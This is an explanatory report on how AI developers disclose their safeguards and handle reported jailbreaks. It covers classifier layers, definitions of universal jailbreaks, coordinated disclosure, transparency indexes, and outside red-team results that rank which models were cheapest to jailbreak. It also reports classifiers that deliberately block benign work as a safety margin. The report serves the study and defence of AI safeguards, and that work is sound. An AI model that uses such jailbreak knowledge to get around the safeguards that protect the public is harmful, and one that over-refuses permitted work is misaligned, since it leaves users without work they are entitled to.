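# What AI developers disclose about their safeguards, and how they respond to reported jailbreaks

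## AI safeguards, jailbreaks and the reporting of flaws

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model for harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and run separate systems that block dangerous answers. They also suspend accounts and search past conversations for misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. Developers therefore have to deal with reports from people who have found jailbreaks. Software companies have had a routine for handling reports of flaws for about thirty years, but AI companies are still working theirs out.

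### The layers of a deployed system

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, makes a convenient example, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes each layer the request would meet. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards.)

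The first layer of safeguards is the model's training. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse disallowed requests, and includes attempted jailbreaks in the training so that Astra still refuses when someone tries to get around its safeguards. An attacker can still get past this layer by using an approach the training didn't cover, or by adjusting the approach over several turns of conversation. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would have to handle the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

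The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it identifies as harmful. Astra's classifiers run in two tiers. A fast one checks whether the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system holds back the output until a further check is complete.

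Anthropic's older safeguard used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer, and attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a replacement called an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the request. Paid testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The counts are small and the two designs guarded different models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

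Some misuse can't be detected from a single message. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. To catch them, the company assesses accounts as well as messages. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a closer automated review, sometimes a human one, and then a stricter setting, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, explains that if a business attaches an identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can cut off one person. Without identifiers, the whole business may temporarily lose access. Vetted security researchers and biologists can apply for looser limits, but an attacker may take over a trusted account.

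The last layer of safeguards is monitoring after the fact. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so that its staff can study jailbreaks and shut down attacks that worked. This happens too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can shorten the time a jailbreak technique stays useful.

Engineers call using several layers of safeguards "defence in depth", and it makes it harder to say whether someone has "jailbroken" a model. If a prompt gets past the refusal training, the classifiers may still block it, and if it gets past both, the developer may still ban the attacker's account an hour later.

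Every layer also blocks some harmless requests by mistake. Some developers deliberately accept many of these false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users see this as the model refusing reasonable work.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

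Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests within the safety margin, which the classifiers were blocking out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of them. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't have to start again for each new task.

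Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary, and the definition used affects how many are counted. OpenAI counts a jailbreak as universal if it can work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned. Cunningham and colleagues use a research definition that requires the technique to work consistently on a majority of the test questions in one field, such as chemical weapons, but their headline result concerns attacks that answered all eight of their questions. All 13 serious jailbreaks against Anthropic's older design answered at least six questions in reasonable detail, but only four answered all eight. A statement that testers found "no universal jailbreak" means little unless the developer also gives the definition, the questions and the hours of testing.

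Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people were using it when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, limit prompt injection to applications that combine trusted instructions from their developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. If an AI agent obeys orders hidden in a web page, for example, the user is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker, and the target is the model's safety rules. However, the security company Pillar Security points out that two standard catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE's ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so a product that promises protection against one may not cover the other.

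An ordinary software bug is typically a mistake in the code. For example, a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, and an attacker uses the gap to take control of the machine. Someone can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned from enormous amounts of text, so there are no faulty lines to correct. The remedy may be more training, a new classifier or a narrower product.

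Some reports involve no jailbreak, because the product readily does something harmful when asked and there is no safeguard to bypass. The term "misuse route" covers any reported way of using a product for harm, with or without a bypass.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software security has a settled way of handling bugs, called coordinated disclosure: the finder reports the flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, a guide from the CERT Coordination Center, which helps finders and companies work together, describes the ideal case. In outline:

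1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor verifies the report and quickly acknowledges it.
2. The vendor says when a fix will be ready, and the finder agrees to publish on the same day. Until then an embargo keeps the flaw from the public.
3. The vendor prepares the fix, known as a patch. The finder may test it before release, and companies that build on the product may receive it early.
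4. On the agreed date both sides publish advisories, which explain the flaw and tell users how to install the patch or limit the damage.
5. The flaw receives a public identifier, a number in the catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as a severity score.

Real cases do not always follow this process. If a vendor stops answering, for example, CERT/CC considers it acceptable for the finder to publish anyway, though it recommends sending the vendor a draft first. The embargo's end date gives a slow vendor a reason to act sooner.

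Much of the system depends on the identifier. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the standards that have developed around CVE numbers: one for naming the affected products, another for classifying the type of weakness, and a third, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for rating severity. A hospital's IT department can look up a CVE number, learn whether its machines are at risk and decide how urgently to act.

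### Why jailbreaks fit this model badly

A software bug usually occurs every time under the same conditions, so a vendor can reproduce it and confirm that it has been fixed. Language models' answers vary by chance, so the same jailbreak may work on the third try and fail on the next five. Cattell and colleagues observe that such models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. They give the example of a spam filter, where one missed email is hardly worth reporting but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is. Likewise, a single harmful answer might be a fluke or the first sign of a reliable technique, and it takes repeated trials to tell which.

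For the same reason, fixing a jailbreak is a matter of degree. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the worst case that figure allows, the technique still works once in a hundred tries. If each try is independent, a person who makes a hundred of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. Account checks might well stop that person sooner, and Anthropic holds that the answers that do get out lack the detail an attacker would need. Still, a per-attempt percentage can make a fix look more effective than it is. OpenAI partly allows for this in one of its tests, which gives an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands them all. The new Fable 5 classifier also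 flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

It is harder for outsiders to confirm a fix to an AI model than a fix to ordinary software. A software patch has a version number, and researchers can compare the program before and after. Most consumer AI models run on the developer's own servers, where, as Cattell and colleagues note, users cannot see which version they are getting and cannot reproduce a problem once the company has dealt with it. If a finder's technique stops working, the cause may be a repair, a side effect of an unrelated update, or chance. Users also have nothing to install, which removes the most practical reason for publishing an advisory.

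One technique can also affect many companies' systems. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the companies and organisations receiving reports do not pass them on by default. The finder must write to each affected developer separately, on forms that require different information and sort harms into incompatible categories. One form has 7 fields and another has 53. (They use "universal" for flaws that affect many systems, not for flaws that unlock many kinds of request.) An embargo also works less well when several companies are affected. If one company fixes the problem in a week and another ignores the email, publication on any date may give attackers a method that still works on some systems.

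Anthropic argued in an early statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that AI developers needed a process for disclosing serious risks to one another. It was piloting one with other labs but admitted that nobody yet knew the best practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would send each report to every organisation subscribed to a relevant tag, such as the name of a model.

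Jailbreaks have no standard identifier like the CVE number for software vulnerabilities, which makes reports harder to route. Cattell and colleagues found two CVE entries in 2024 that concerned machine-learning systems themselves, and noted that entries for software running on a company's own servers are rare. Without an identifier, two researchers may report the same technique under different descriptions, and a customer has no entry to check. There is also no common scale for severity, though Anthropic and several partners began drafting one in 2026.

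### What a developer can disclose

Because there is no public catalogue, outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. Developers can publish the design of their safeguards, the processes they follow, or measurements of how well the safeguards perform. A document may cover one of these in detail and omit the others.

Information about a safeguard's design covers which layers exist, what they look for and which products they protect. One example is the description of Astra's two tiers of classifiers. Readers can use this information to spot gaps, such as a product that lacks a layer, but not to tell how often the layers fail. Some design details could help attackers, so developers have a fair reason to withhold them. OpenAI presents its account of Astra's safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal report that contains such details.

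Processes are what the company's staff do, including arranging tests before release, giving outsiders a place to send reports, and answering those reports at any hour. OpenAI states that four private organisations red-teamed Astra's safeguards, meaning that they attacked the system with the company's permission, and that a rapid-response team handles new findings around the clock. Outsiders can judge whether the company keeps such a promise only by how it treats actual reports.

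Performance figures need the most careful reading. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from one set of hostile prompts that OpenAI chose, so it does not estimate how often the whole system fails in ordinary use. The share of attacks blocked should also be reported with the false positive rate, because a system that refused everything would score perfectly. The system card gives both for a test by SecureBio, a non-profit research group. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused more of the harmless ones, allowing 95.3%, down from 99%.

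Safeguards can sometimes be made more resistant to jailbreaks while flagging less traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, about one exchange in 2,000, whereas an earlier version had refused 0.38%. They also report that the final system held up best against their testers. Anthropic made these measurements on its own system, using traffic that nobody else can examine.

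### Measuring the response to a report

Four measures describe how well a company responds once a report arrives.

Time to acknowledgement is the time between a report and the first substantive reply from a human. Automatic receipts do not count, because they show only that the form works. Outsiders can easily check this measure, because the person who reported the flaw has both dates.

Time to fix is the time between the report and a change that stops the reported technique. The company usually knows the date of that change best, and the finder can confirm it only by trying the technique again after the claimed fix. Because jailbreaks work intermittently, one failed attempt proves little. A useful retest repeats the technique enough times to compare its success rate before and after the fix, and ideally someone other than the developer runs it.

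A fix may be quick because it is shallow. If a classifier learns to recognise the exact wording in a report, a slightly reworded version may still get through. The third measure is therefore the share of reworded or adapted versions that the fix also stops. That share depends on who writes the variants and how hard they try. OpenAI reports that systematic variations on known jailbreaks produced no working exploits in its benchmark tests of Astra, but that its searches for new methods found further jailbreaks, for which it then added mitigations.

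The last measure is whether the fix lasts. Developers replace models every few months and loosen classifiers when customers complain about false positives, and either change can make an old jailbreak work again. OpenAI has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model, so protection built for one does not automatically carry over to the next. It does regression testing by running old jailbreaks against each new system, and it reports no material regressions for Astra among those it tried. An outsider can make the same check only by keeping the original prompts and retrying them months later, on an account the company has not banned.

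## What developers publish about their safeguards

Most of what outsiders know about a model's safeguards comes from its system card, which some companies call a model card or a safety report. Each company decides what to include, apart from a few items that newer laws require.

Companies also revise these documents after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and two days later the company issued a corrected version with a list of changes. Most were small, such as American spellings and a wrong model name on some charts. But according to one entry, an earlier version had described the initial form of the safeguard on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Anyone who quotes a system card should therefore say which version they used. Anthropic also publishes a longer assessment, with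 redactions, of the dangers its models pose. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the scope of those redactions.

### Six developers compared

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, other public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table gives their findings for six of the companies, including xAI, now part of SpaceX, and DeepSeek, one of three Chinese developers in the index. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and "sycophancy" means that it tells users what they want to hear.

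| Developer and model | Harms tested | Tests with refusals or filters removed | Outside testing before release | Stated time for handling reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Yes | UK AI Security Institute. Length of access not given. Testers may publish after company review | None given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, misalignment | Yes | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular. Up to three weeks. Pre-release results need OpenAI's approval | None given |
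| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Yes, by outside testers | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis. Up to three weeks. Google DeepMind writes the public summary | A "sensible timeframe" |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and others. Length and publication terms not given | None given |
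| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Dual-use knowledge, deception, sycophancy | Yes | None specified | Usually about three weeks, but model behaviour is out of scope |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None found for AI research, misalignment or manipulation | None found | None found | No reporting programme found |

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then, so the table shows how each company reported in spring 2026.

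Many outside testers measure what a model can do, so a list of testers doesn't show that anyone attacked the safeguards. Apollo Research, for example, looks for deception and scheming. Meta hired two firms to test the safeguards themselves. Scale AI checked whether the model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI checked how well it withstood jailbreaks. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototype versions of its safeguards, along with unpublished information such as the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content. Testers who know how a safeguard works can search for its weak points much faster than those who have to guess.

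The periods of access are also hard to interpret. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access for any outside tester was more than two weeks and at most three. This is calendar time, so it could cover a team of ten working full-time or one person trying a few prompts each afternoon.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for more detail on its evaluations. This avoids repetition if the two models behave alike, but readers have to judge how much of the older evidence still applies.

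DeepSeek's nearly empty row could mean that the company ran no tests or that it ran some and published nothing. Developers' survey answers can sometimes show which is true. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, but DeepSeek didn't reply to the survey.

The table omits how often safeguards fail or block harmless requests, because none of the index's 37 indicators covers whether developers publish those rates. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra gives both rates for SecureBio's biology test. Anthropic's figures are more scattered. A research paper gives the share of traffic that its classifiers flag, and a post about Fable 5's return gives the block rate for one reported technique. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, names the extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity.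 Its summary reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and no critical jailbreak. Like "no universal jailbreak", "no critical jailbreak" depends on how the term is defined and how many hours of testing were done.

Relative figures can also mislead when the starting rate is missing. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. If the classifiers had been blocking 10% of biology requests, the new rate would be 1.5%, and if they had been blocking 1%, it would be 0.15%. Neither rate would show whether a larger number of dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic still bars work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which suggests that it reduced the range of topics the classifiers cover but kept the most dangerous ones.

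### Anthropic's list of blocked cybersecurity requests

In July 2026, after temporarily suspending Fable 5 in response to a US government directive, Anthropic published a much more specific disclosure. It sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and described how the model's classifiers should treat each one.

Prohibited uses are those that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, sabotaging a water plant or hijacking the systems that route internet traffic. The classifiers should block all of these. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques in this category, including ways of evading antivirus software. It blocks them anyway because of the harm they can do and how often they appear in real attacks.

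High-risk dual use covers the daily work of professional security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. A tester and a criminal might type the same request, but they differ in who they are and whether they have authorisation. Anthropic expects to block such requests until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. The category also includes finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss.

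Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction" of them. These blocked requests make up much of the company's safety margin.

Benign use includes debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic does not intend to block any of this, so blocking it is likely to be a false positive.

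Anthropic also lists topics these classifiers don't cover, such as fraud, cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these topics, and the company doesn't consider others harmful. It also doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), because it publishes those instructions itself.

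Outsiders can test the classifiers against this list. If the classifiers block a programmer's debugging request, the programmer can point to the benign category. Someone with a jailbreak can check whether it got the model to answer a request that Anthropic meant to block. A researcher could also send the model several hundred varied requests from the benign category and count the blocks. If none of 300 randomly chosen requests was blocked, the researcher could be about 95% confident that the false positive rate for that kind of request was below 1%.

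In a similar effort, an anonymous tester gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects and counted how many the safety classifier blocked, using Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. The write-up, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, begins by warning that the results hold only for the moment of the test, because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its own servers without changing the model. Anthropic likewise says that its list describes current intentions and may change.

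The list gives no measured rate for any category, so "a large fraction" of low-risk requests might be 30% or 80%. Outsiders also can't easily measure how many prohibited requests get through, because they would have to send many requests for ransomware and risk a ban.

Some of the boundaries are also hard to apply. Anthropic classes taking malware apart as benign but prohibits debugging it, and an analyst who repairs a damaged sample to study it is doing both. It also classes education and certification as benign but penetration testing, the subject of many security certificates, as high-risk. A student revising for one of those exams could reasonably expect their questions to be treated as either.

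Another boundary depends on what other companies release. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. When a competitor widely releases a stronger model that can find some of those flaws, requests to find them move from high-risk to low-risk. To apply this rule, an outsider would need to know which models Anthropic compares Fable 5 with and when it last did so, and the list includes neither.

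### Results with and without safeguards

If a company reports that its model gave dangerous answers to only 2% of harmful requests, the safeguards may be strong, or the model may lack the knowledge to give such answers. The difference matters once somebody finds a jailbreak, because a jailbreak bypasses the safeguards but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report two sets of results. Pre-mitigation tests measure what the model can do before the developer adds any safeguards, which shows how bad the consequences could be if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model and removed them. Post-mitigation tests measure whether the finished system refuses dangerous requests, including when someone is trying to get around its safeguards. These results show how well the safeguards performed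 in the test, which helps readers judge how likely a failure is.

FAR.AI illustrated the argument with four models that were current around the start of 2025. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated the models' knowledge by asking weapons-relevant chemistry questions harmless enough to pass the filters. It then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

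OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored highest, answering 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with fewer than 15%. Although o1, Claude and Gemini all had low compliance rates, o1's safety depended much more on its refusals holding up, because it could answer considerably more of the chemistry questions. FAR.AI concluded that o1 appeared safe for controlled access through OpenAI's servers as long as nobody could steal the model or retrain it to stop refusing.

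FAR.AI acknowledged that its cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. The knowledge scores are also only a rough guide, because someone who removed the safeguards and worked to draw out the model's abilities might get more from it.

At that time, FAR.AI found that OpenAI had published both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic had published only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all described tests on versions of their models with refusals removed or reduced, according to the Future of Life Institute. Reporting on what models can do without safeguards has therefore become much more common among American developers.

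FAR.AI's method of estimating knowledge from outside would be harder to use on Fable 5, because Fable 5's classifiers also block many harmless science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% (second place) to 55.56% (94th) once the effect of the safeguards was included. One would expect a drop of that size if the classifiers blocked about two in five questions and each block counted as a wrong answer.

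The effect was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, where Claude Opus 4.8 took over any task that triggered Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, so the safeguards must have diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

The article argues that neither kind of score establishes how capable Fable 5 is. A score without the classifiers measures a model the public can't use, and a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a setting. The objection is fair for someone choosing a model to buy, but a score without the classifiers is still useful for judging the risk of misuse, because it shows roughly what an attacker with a universal jailbreak would gain.

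Some customers can also legitimately use a less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic published every misuse test for both, readers could see how much difference the extra safeguards make. Mowshowitz's chapter-by-chapter review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the system card for both has chapters on cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of AI agents.

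### How outside graders score disclosure

Two well-known indexes grade AI companies partly or wholly on what they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University and other institutions, covers only transparency. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.) The index's third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), grades 13 companies against 100 indicators, based on what each has disclosed about its flagship model.

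aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, with IBM at the top and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom. The average was 58 in 2024, but some of the fall comes from changes to the test rather than greater secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the graders added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek.

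A company's score also depends on whether it cooperates, because taking part gives it a chance to raise its score by disclosing more. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team wrote the reports for the other six, which included Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. In the 2024 round, developers who took part released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

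The total score is only a rough measure for readers interested in jailbreaks, because the indicators range from the data and other resources behind a model to its use after release. A company could score well by describing its training data thoroughly while publishing little about its safeguards. The 2025 scores also describe models that are now old, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety practices more broadly, with 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each expert decided what mattered most. The institute then averaged the experts' grades for each area, and averaged the area grades to get an overall grade.

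| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- |

Risk assessment has the most to do with safeguards. Under the institute's grading scale, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The leading companies lost marks partly because none had run a controlled trial of how much its graded model would help a person cause harm or commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations.

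Even this grade is fairly weak evidence of whether a company's safeguards work. Three of its six indicators cover how the company measures dangerous abilities, and a fourth covers whether outsiders reviewed those measurements. The other two cover outside testing before release and rewards for reporting flaws, but outside testers often examine the model's abilities too. A company could therefore earn a good grade by measuring dangerous abilities carefully, even if its classifiers were easy to bypass.

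The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before the date on Fable 5's system card. Anthropic's C+ is therefore based on Opus 4.7 and does not reflect the July list of blocked requests.

The institute acknowledges the main weakness of its method, which is that it relies mostly on public information, cannot check companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that simply publishes little. The difference matters to users because a secretive company with good safeguards would protect them better than an open company with bad ones.

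Reviews of published documents can also produce contradictory findings. The index lists a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks among Meta's strengths. The evidence sheet the experts received describes Meta's programme as limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. Both might be accurate if they refer to different programmes, but a researcher reporting a jailbreak would need to know which one applies.

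Some of the indicators have little to do with safeguards. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company might reject that call for reasons unrelated to how it handles misuse.

According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of Partnership on AI, a non-profit, examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to study what 13 providers publish once their models are in use. Among other things, they assessed whether the providers had improved their reporting of incidents and policy violations. This is closer to how companies handle jailbreaks than most of the indicators in the two indexes. Partnership on AI's *2026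 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies disclose information privately.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others, have signed a private agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities in AI models, worrying capabilities and threats. The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. Someone who reports a serious jailbreak to one company would therefore have no way of knowing whether or when the others learn of it.

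## What outside testers can and cannot establish

Outsiders can check some of what companies claim about their safeguards by attacking the systems. Two organisations have published detailed results. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on several companies' models and counted how many worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long its experts took to find a jailbreak.

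### FAR.AI's test of four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly by adapting ideas from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others disguise its wording or push the model to comply. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the team tried 1,000 that the software picked at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer designed.

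The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. In each field, the team first tried every combination on eight requests. If a combination worked on at least four, the team tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one field.

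| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert designs | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's designs were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations. Both methods did well in the same fields, so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also found. The expert hadn't tailored the designs to any one model, so someone concentrating on Grok might do better.

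The table's costs for Grok and Gemini are the testers' spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. A more elaborate estimate accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a technique is reliable. Excluding biology, it gives $102 to $206 per field for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rank the same under both estimates. Both assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

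The results for Grok and Gemini are good evidence that both had serious gaps in their safeguards in the summer of 2026. An automated grader decided which answers counted as successes. People checked 600 of its decisions and found that it had counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. However, the team did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so some may have contained mistakes that would have stopped an attacker.

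The zeros are harder to interpret, because the grader also missed 23.6% of the real successes, including 33% in biology. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. But if the grader missed a third of successes at random, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably weren't random, because the grader also missed 27% of successes on explosives and the team still found universal jailbreaks there. Even so, the biology result is less reassuring than it looks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field, which doesn't match the technical report's finding for biology.

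Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only with fixed attacks, which are written in advance, and both models withstood them. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. They also tested the models only in conversation, not as agents that use tools and carry out long tasks.

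Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of these two models. It may have been found before or after FAR.AI's tests. Their article appeared on 3 August, five days after FAR.AI announced its results, and Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of jailbreak requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, so it looks weaker there than in FAR.AI's tests. But OpenAI reports that figure in a discussion of the model's trained refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the whole system, including any classifiers that might have blocked the answers.

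### How long AISI's experts took

AISI works with the leading companies to attack their safeguards, and it uses a stricter test of success than FAR.AI. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak that elicits answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the time of the report, which covers models released up to October 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

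The time this took varied enormously. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's safeguards team, gave three comparisons:

| Comparison | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different harms | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
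| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

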